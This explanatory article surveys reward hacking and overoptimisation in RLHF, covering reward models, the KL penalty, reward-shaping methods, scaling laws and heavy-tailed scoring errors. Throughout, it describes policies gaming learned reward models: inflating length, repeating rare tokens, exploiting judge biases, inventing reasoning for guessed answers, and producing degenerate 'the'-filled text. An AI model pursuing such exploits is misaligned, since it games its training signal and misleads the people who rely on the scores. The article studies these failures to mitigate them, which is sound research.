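# Reward shaping and the exploitation of learned reward models in reinforcement learning

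## How an agent is trained on a learned score, and what shaping changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a number called the reward for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, so engineers train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict how good an output is, and use its score as the agent's reward. This score is a proxy reward because it stands in for true quality, meaning how good an output really is, by a judgement the agent did not train on.

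An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy can raise the proxy reward by producing better outputs or by producing outputs that the reward model overrates. Researchers call the latter reward hacking. In many runs, true quality rises with the proxy at first, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. This later stage is known as overoptimisation.

Reward shaping is one family of remedies for the exploitation of learned reward models. The engineer leaves the reward model unchanged but changes its scores before the agent learns from them, for instance by capping high scores or passing all scores through a curve that flattens. We can see why this might or might not help by following a score through one training run.

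### One training run

The best-studied setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three stages. First, a language model learns to follow instructions from written examples. Next, people compare its responses, and engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher on the reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established this procedure, used roughly 10,000 written examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The base policy, written π₀ below, is the language model at the start of reinforcement learning.

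In the comparison stage a person reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links such choices to scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives A an 88% chance of winning. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Engineers train it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

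With this way of fitting, only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so a score of 5 means nothing on its own. The comparisons also give poor estimates of large differences. A gap of 4 corresponds to winning 98.2% of the time and a gap of 8 to winning 99.97%, and a few dozen human choices are barely enough to distinguish the two. Yet an agent that maximises the score gains as much from moving from 4 to 8 as from moving from 0 to 4.

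During reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the responses that scored better than expected more probable and the rest less probable. The usual setup treats a whole response as one action with one score. The difference between that score and the expected score is called the advantage, and the two most common algorithms compute it differently.

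Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses an additional network, the critic, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that arrived minus the critic's prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four responses scoring 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

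### The KL penalty and its solution

Left to itself, this loop can carry the policy a long way from where it began. Engineers therefore usually charge the policy for the distance, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The policy π then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from π, and the KL term the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over such responses. The number β is the penalty weight. PPO implementations usually subtract the charge from the reward, while GRPO implementations add it to the training loss. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 include the penalty, though many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers turn it off.

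This objective has an exact solution:

π★(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π★ multiplies each response's base probability by exp(score / β), where β is the penalty weight, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. This follows from rearranging the objective as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π★). The policy π doesn't affect the first term, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π★ and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π★.

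If two responses have base probabilities of 90% and 10% and scores of 0 and 2, then with β = 1 the weight of the rarer response grows by a factor of 7.4 and its probability rises to 45%. With β = 0.5, the factor is 55 and the probability is 86%. The formula gives the probabilities that training moves toward, but a real run stops after a finite number of steps and may not reach them.

If the score is the sum of true quality and an error, the multiplier in the formula equals exp(quality / β) times exp(error / β). An overrated response therefore has its probability multiplied by the same factor as an accurately scored response with the same score.

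### Why the score stops tracking quality

A reward model's errors tend to grow during training, so errors that were small when engineers tested it can come to matter. The reward model learned from comparisons between responses, often the base policy's own, and it is most accurate on similar ones. Training changes which responses it has to score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of responses that were rare in the evaluator's training data. On these responses, surface features that used to accompany quality come to dominate the score. Length is the classic example, and others are an authoritative tone and tidy formatting.

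Reward hacking is a different problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so testing it on new examples reveals the problem. A policy that hacks its reward gets higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, so testing it on new prompts won't reveal the hacking if the same reward model scores the responses. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise the score.

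In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined whether a proxy can leave things out without ever misleading. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Their main theorem shows that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards has the same expected value under every policy.

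A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking an action in a state times how often the policy takes it there. Two different reward functions give two such sums over the same frequencies. Unless both sums increase fastest in the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

Their cleaning robot example shows how narrow the exceptions are. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or not, but this guarantee fails if the robot's policy can be random, as a language model's is. Cleaning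 only the attic, with probability 0.6, then scores 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen scores lower on the proxy, at 0.5, but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

According to a plain-language summary of Skalse's *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, the result extends to policies that are nearly optimal, nearly deterministic or sufficiently close to a given base policy, so staying near the base policy does not avoid the problem. For a finite list of policies, non-trivial unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' visiting frequencies must not all lie on one line, a condition that the original proof used but the theorem did not state. Skalse expects little practical use from the finite case, because such a proxy can be just a slight perturbation of the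 true reward.

The theorem establishes that a harmful change of policy exists, but an actual training run may never come near it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of unhackability arguably too strict for this reason. A shaped score is also a reward function, so the theorem applies to it too, and shaping a flawed proxy will not in general make it unhackable. Shaping can, however, change which policies training is likely to reach.

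### The forms of shaping

Five forms of shaping recur in the experiments. Below, r is the reward model's score for a response, and r₀ is its score for a reference response to the same prompt, such as one written by the base policy.

A **fixed ceiling** replaces any score above a chosen value c with c. Some implementations clip scores on both sides, to the range −c to c. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of policies that learn to write increasingly long responses, tested this two-sided version. Some values of c worked better than no clipping, but finding them took tuning, and a range as narrow as −1 to 1 could hinder useful learning.

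A **moving clip range** uses limits that move with the policy's recent scores, typically their mean m plus or minus k standard deviations s. It trims scores that are unusual compared with recent ones, but it sets no lasting limit because the range rises as the policy's scores improve. With s = 1 and k = 2, a score of 8 is cut to 4 when the mean is 2, but is left unchanged once the mean reaches 7.

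A **pass-or-fail threshold** gives 1 to every score of at least t and 0 to everything below.

The **sigmoid** method applies the function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula to r − r₀. The result, between 0 and 1, is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response would beat the reference. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* proposed this method in 2025 under the name Preference As Reward, and averages the value over several references to make it more stable. According to the paper, the method is attractive because the curve has an upper bound and is steepest at zero, where training begins.

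The **log-sigmoid** takes the logarithm of that probability. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives it from the goal of maximizing the log-probability that a response is good, judged against the reference response. The argument for it is that an improvement should earn less when the response is already good, whereas the raw score rewards every improvement equally.

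| Shaping | Formula | r = −2 | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | −2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Fixed ceiling, c = 3 | min(r, c) | −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Moving clip range, m = 2, s = 1, k = 2 | r, limited to m ± k·s | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pass-or-fail threshold, t = 2 | 1 if r ≥ t, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, r₀ = 1 | σ(r − r₀) | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.999 |
| Log-sigmoid, r₀ = 1 | log σ(r − r₀) | −3.049 | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.001 |

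The sigmoid and log-sigmoid both flatten above the reference, but they differ below it. There the sigmoid flattens again, so a policy gains almost nothing by improving a terrible response to a poor one. The log-sigmoid keeps falling almost linearly, so the policy still gains reward by improving bad responses.

### Two things that look like shaping

In an older sense, "reward shaping" means adding bonuses that guide an agent towards a distant goal. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that such a bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it has the form γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. In a maze, Φ might be minus the distance to the exit. With γ = 1, a step towards the exit then adds 1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 1. The bonuses along any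 route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so walking in a circle adds nothing.

This method, called potential-based shaping, speeds up learning when the reward is right. It does not correct a wrong reward, because the policy that best exploits that reward remains optimal. The five forms above are of interest because they do not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

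PPO also has its own form of clipping, which limits how much each batch of responses changes the policy and leaves the score unchanged. PPO takes several learning steps on each batch. It tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and limits that ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a well-scored token has become more than 1.2 times as likely, the batch no longer pushes its probability higher. The ratio starts again from 1 with the next batch, so the policy can still change by any amount over many batches. Even so, the limit may slow hacking. Chen and colleagues found that, with reward clipping switched off, a tighter ratio range improved results by about 2.5 points at comparable response lengths, on a scale where 50 means parity with the base policy.

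### Why keeping the ranking still changes the outcome

Ceilings and thresholds turn some unequal scores into ties, but the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid keep responses to the same prompt in the order of their raw scores. If training only searched for the top-scoring response, applying either curve would make no difference.

Applying a sigmoid to the scores keeps responses in the same order but can reverse the order of policies, because a policy is a distribution over responses and training raises its average reward. Suppose one policy always produces a response that scores 3, while a riskier one scores 8 half the time and −1 the other half. The riskier policy has the higher average raw score, 3.5 to 3. After a sigmoid centered at r₀ = 1, it has the lower average, 0.56 to 0.88.

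Skalse and colleagues show that a smooth true reward and a step function that looks like a simplified version of it can form a hackable pair. For example, suppose three outcomes have true values of 10, 4 and 3, and the pass mark is 3.5. A policy that always chooses the 4 passes every time. A policy that chooses the 10 or the 3 with equal probability passes only half the time, but its average true value is 6.5. Training on a threshold can therefore favor the worse policy even when the underlying score is perfect.

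With the KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters. With β = 1, a response scoring 8 gains on one scoring 3 by a factor of exp(5), about 148. The sigmoid reduces that factor to 1.13. With the log-sigmoid, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so each response's base probability is multiplied by its estimated chance of beating the reference. A response level with the reference has a chance of one half, so no other response can more than double its odds against it, however high its score. With β = 0.1, the limit rises from a factor of 2 to 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024.

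Shaping shrinks the scores, so an unchanged β restrains the policy more strongly. If a study adds a sigmoid and keeps β fixed, part of any benefit may come from the stronger restraint rather than the shape of the curve.

Subtracting the reference score r₀ does not by itself change the optimal policy, because r₀ is the same for every response to a prompt and Z(x) absorbs it. When a nonlinear function is then applied to the difference, the subtraction determines where each prompt's responses fall on the curve, and therefore which improvements still raise the shaped reward appreciably.

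The learning algorithm can also undo some of the shaping. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scaling all the scores in a group by the same positive factor has no effect. In a group of two, the better response gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1 whatever the gap between them, so a sigmoid changes neither advantage. A ceiling that makes the two scores equal removes the signal. In larger groups, a sigmoid changes the relative spacing between responses, but if all the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, the division enlarges their tiny differences again.

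### Measuring true quality

To tell whether shaping worked, researchers need a measure of quality that the policy was not trained on. They have used four such measures, and each can be misleading.

Much of the controlled work relies on a gold reward model, a larger model that stands in for human judges. It labels the comparisons used to train the proxy reward model, then scores the trained policy. Scoring takes little effort, so researchers can plot "true" quality, as measured by the gold model, throughout a run. But the gold model is also learned and may be wrong about unusual responses, and its labels lack the disagreements and lapses of real people.

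Language-model judges, which pick the better of two responses, favour longer ones. Chen and colleagues point to open models that climbed the AlpacaEval leaderboard by exploiting this bias in its judge, GPT-4. If the reward model has the same bias, reward hacking looks like progress in the evaluation. To address this, they plotted the judge's verdicts against average response length and compared policies only at similar lengths. This method controls for length bias but not for any others the judge may have.

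Human ratings come closest to measuring what RLHF is meant to improve, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Raters are also inconsistent and can prefer a long, well-formatted response even when it is no more helpful. Because the reward model was trained on human judgments, a policy that exploits people's biases may earn undeservedly high scores from both the reward model and the final raters.

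Some tasks have answers that can be checked without subjective judgment, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. But a check misses anything it doesn't test. Wang and colleagues note that a policy can guess the correct final answer, invent reasoning for it, and still get full marks. Most of what people ask a chat model to do has no such check.

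## Training on a reward model without shaping

The failure appeared in video games before anyone measured it in language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games on a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. Normally they kept collecting comparisons and updating the reward model while the agent trained. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. A program that knew the game score supplied the comparisons in this test, so careless human judges did not cause the failure. The agent's play had moved away from the play in the early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of what the game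 rewards.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. For each of nine games, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed.

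*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the behavior of two of these agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. The reward models gave points for situations that usually come just before a real reward. An agent is rewarded only once for completing the level, which ends the game, but it can collect points for the top rung indefinitely. Capping the score for any one moment would not prevent this, because the agent gains by collecting the same score repeatedly, however small it is.

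In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When feedback continued, annotators could penalise an exploit as soon as it became common, but this requires new judgements throughout training. The three-stage RLHF procedure also freezes the reward model after fitting it, before policy training begins.

### Measuring the rise and fall

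In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be trained against a fixed reward model before true quality falls. The 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT stood in for human judges as the "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In most experiments, the base policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on written examples. They shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero.

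They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, usually with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the base policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Picking in this way still changes the distribution of responses, and the size of the change has an exact formula. If a response outscores a fraction F of what the base policy writes, best-of-n makes it n·F^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen responses gives

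KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Choosing the best of 4 responses moves the distribution by 0.64 nats, the best of 1,000 by 5.9, and the best of 60,000 by 10.

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Gao and colleagues wrote d for this square root and found that two short formulas fit the average gold score:

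best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) differ between the two methods. A larger a makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger b bends the curve down sooner. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying out shapes rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very beginning of a run.

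To illustrate the reinforcement-learning curve with invented coefficients, suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.25, and the proxy score rises by 0.7 for each unit of d. The proxy score is linear here because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 | 1.01 |
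| 8 | 64 | 5.6 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 121 | 7.7 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 256 | 11.2 | −1.49 |

The gold score peaks where its slope, a − b − b·log d, equals zero. This happens at log d = a/b − 1 = 1.4, which gives d = 4.06, a KL divergence of 16.4 nats, and a gold score of b·d = 1.01. By d = 11, the policy is back to its starting quality, although its proxy score is nearly three times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) with a value of a²/(4b), and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

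The two methods reach their peaks at very different KL divergences. PPO moves much further from the base policy for the same improvement or deterioration. A policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, and all of them count towards KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. A KL limit that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for another.

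The curves are also averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model also makes mistakes.

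### Why the curve bends

Random scoring error doesn't have to produce a peak. Suppose a response's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. The expected quality then rises in a straight line with the proxy score, with slope

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real quality. Selecting for higher scores therefore raises real quality by less than it raises the score, but it continues to raise quality however far the selection goes.

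Gao and colleagues link this kind of loss to the constant a. In the worked example, the loss would be the gap between the proxy's slope of 0.7 and a = 0.6. They attribute the downward bend mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from, but this is an interpretation of the fit. Other causes could produce a similar curve. For example, errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution can also lower true quality.

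### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies raised the peak, and the constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for all sizes and let only b shrink as the proxy grew. A small decrease in b has a large effect because b appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. In the worked example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises the gold score there from 1.01 to 1.48.

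More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on this task. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, training four times on the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and training once on 8,000 gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues could not find as clean a rule for the effect of data as for the effect of model size.

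Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation. Both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, which suggests that the larger policy did not find the reward model's errors sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and they warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might break the pattern.

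### What the KL penalty added

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several weights for the KL penalty. At equal KL divergence from the base policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. A heavier penalty made a run settle closer to the base policy, with about the same gold score as an unpenalised run at that distance. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, which ends a run before the gold score declines. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend strongly on their training settings.

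Collecting fresh comparisons during training offers a larger gain, at least in theory. Suppose engineers retrain the reward model at regular intervals, so that k successive reward models each guide the policy over a distance of d/k. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the formula gives an extra gain of b·d·log k. In the worked example, one reward model used up to d = 4 yields 1.01, while four reward models, each used for a distance of 1, yield 0.60 each, or 2.40 in total. The calculation can't be extended to ever shorter distances, because the formula fails near d = 0, but the predicted benefit of retraining agrees with what Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari.

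Performance can still peak and then decline without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on a summarisation task, using models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates generally rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the base policy, although the largest model showed little or no decline under one of the methods. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The evidence for a peak is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

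### Why more comparisons allow so little extra optimisation

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the rule for data that Gao and colleagues could not find. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K the permitted KL divergence in nats, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The theory treats optimisation as picking one response from a very large pool. The true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of the pool is relevant to a given prompt.

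M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They contain no information about any other response, so picking one of the others gives average quality. Even perfect use of the data therefore can't beat the best relevant response in it, and the data contains on average at most 2pM relevant responses.

The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. For a normal distribution, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 and the best of 10,000 is 3.85, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. For large N, the best draw is on average close to √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, which is where the square root and logarithm in the rule come from.

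A KL divergence limit of K nats similarly restricts a policy to concentrating on roughly the best one in e^K of the base policy's responses, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies. If K is small, the policy can't make full use of the information in the comparisons, and if K is larger than about log(pM), the policy selects more finely than the comparisons can support.

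Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes close to the limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses takes about M comparisons and ranks the whole set, so the policy can choose the best one. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so when M is large the gain is smaller by a factor of only √2. The rule keeps the same form when the comparisons contain random errors.

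Increasing the number of comparisons M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%. Doubling √log M would require raising M to the fourth power, from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest dataset had 300 comparisons on each of 1,000 prompts. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

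A curve in log M, without the square root, reached 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy the difference between the two curves was not statistically significant. The square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with error-free labels. When the labels were noisy, with a third differing from the error-free ones, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The data thus firmly support logarithmic growth, but the case for the square root depends more on the theory. That theory assumes normally distributed quality, whereas the gold scores were skewed on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

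Besides best-of-n, they tested the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective by reweighting the 8,192 responses, and the peaks followed the same rule. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

### Where to stop

The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow in step with log(pM). Since p is unknown for real datasets, this rule doesn't give a stopping point in nats, but it does give the effect of adding data. Ten times as many comparisons justify log 10, or 2.3, extra nats, whatever p is. In best-of-n sampling, that means ten times as many candidates. The figure is a poor guide for PPO, which needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement. The experiments tested how high the peak rises with more data, but not whether it moves to a higher KL divergence at this rate.

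Early stopping means saving copies of the policy during training, evaluating each one with a judge that the policy did not train on, and keeping the best. The proxy score can't show where quality peaks, because it rises both before and after the peak. A policy's accuracy at ranking responses is not a safe guide either. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately their policies' implicit rewards predicted preferences and how good the policies' summaries were. Quality can also peak surprisingly early. With loose KL limits, their policies did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data.

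If the formula of Gao and colleagues holds, stopping a reinforcement-learning run too early loses less of the gain than stopping it too late. Whatever the values of a and b, a run that stops at half the peak's distance d has 85% of the maximum gain, while a run that continues to twice the peak's distance keeps only 61%. Half the distance corresponds to a quarter of the KL divergence, so the last 15% of the gain requires three quarters of the KL divergence reached at the peak.

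In a long enough run, training on an unshaped reward can take the policy well past its peak in true quality, so almost anything that slows training will look like an improvement when the final policies are compared. A shaped reward adds something only if it reaches a higher true quality than the best checkpoint from the unshaped run, or if it holds that quality without needing an outside judge to decide when to stop training.

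Early stopping also ends training on every prompt at once, at a point chosen from the average, even though the proxy goes wrong at different points on different prompts, as it did with the sponge and the tornado. Shaping might overcome this limitation. Some researchers have therefore used such curves to set a threshold on the score, so that training can continue on responses that still have room to improve.

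## Rare, extreme scoring errors: what a KL penalty and a ceiling can do

Normally distributed scoring errors that are unrelated to quality only slow the improvement in quality, but very large errors can cancel it altogether if they are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a policy can then gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from its starting point, while its true quality stays the same. The result is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

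### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) of exceeding a high value x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means exp(s·x) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive s. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

The normal distribution is light-tailed. A value more than 10 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 10⁻²³. The Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 is a simple heavy-tailed distribution. On average, it produces a value above 10 once in 1,000 draws and a value above 1,000 once in a billion. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy-tailed data.

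### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

Suppose the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed. Choose a high score t, take all the outputs that score above it, and raise their total probability to c/t, where c is any number smaller than t. Scale down all other outputs slightly to make room. The favoured outputs each score more than t, so together they add more than c to the average score. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly

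(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(X > t) ).

For the Pareto distribution above and c = 10, the numbers are as follows.

| t | Base probability of scoring above t | New probability | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.000001 | 15 | 0.00003 |

As t grows, the gain stays the same while the KL divergence falls towards zero. A larger c gives a larger gain, and a high enough t makes the divergence just as small. With normally distributed scores, the same change at t = 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats, because the base policy almost never produces such a score. Exponential tails are the boundary case. If P(X > x) = exp(−x), the divergence settles near c nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that under any light-tailed distribution a limited KL divergence allows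 only a limited gain, and that the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

They then extended the result from scores to language models. A model builds a response one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore multiply the probability of each whole response by a factor that depends only on its score, then work out the token probabilities that produce this distribution.

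The result for light tails explains why true quality stays at the base level. If quality is light-tailed under the base policy, a policy with almost no KL divergence from it has almost the same average quality, whatever happens to its score. This part of the argument requires quality to be light-tailed, but not independent of error. If both are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence doesn't restrict the average of either, and average quality could take almost any value.

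Such a policy would be hard to recognise from its outputs. In the second row of the table, it behaves like the base policy 99.99% of the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog version of the work, at first said it was impossible to tell the two policies apart by observation, but now says it is "difficult". The change followed a reader's objection that training would have to sample the extreme outputs to reinforce them, and that scores so far above the rest would be easy to spot.

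The objection also limits what the theorem implies for training. No real run will sample an output with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁵ by chance, so the policy could reach it only through a series of less extreme outputs, each scoring a little higher than the last. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training normally finds these policies. With a fixed penalty weight, they think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case quality may grow too. They are more worried about runs that adjust the penalty to hold KL divergence at a target. Once the average reward is large, a policy trained this way can earn more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its ordinary outputs fall.

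To test for this failure, Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score plus an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They adjusted the penalty to aim for a fixed KL divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it wrote little else, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Every extra "the" raised the reward, which gave the policy a gradual path that other extreme errors may lack. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented the collapse.

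### What independence adds, and what happens without it

Kwa and colleagues proved a more favorable result for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

They found the same split between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when they replaced the KL penalty with a cut-off that keeps only outputs scoring above t. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, average quality rises indefinitely as t rises. If they are independent but heavy-tailed, average quality returns to its base value, as long as the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error, and the size of that error gives no information about quality.

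A simulation of best-of-n sampling gave results consistent with this. Quality varied twice as much as error in most trials, so the score was a good guide to ordinary outputs. With normally distributed errors, quality kept rising up to n = 65,536. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked at an n between 100 and 1,000 and then declined. With the heaviest-tailed errors, it never rose appreciably.

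Real errors probably depend on quality, and light tails alone do not guarantee improvement. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The score is right on average at every level of quality. But a score above 6 comes from a mediocre output with a large error about once in 1,000 draws, and from an output whose quality is above 6 about once in a billion. The average quality of outputs that score above a cut-off therefore cannot get far above 1, however high the cut-off is.

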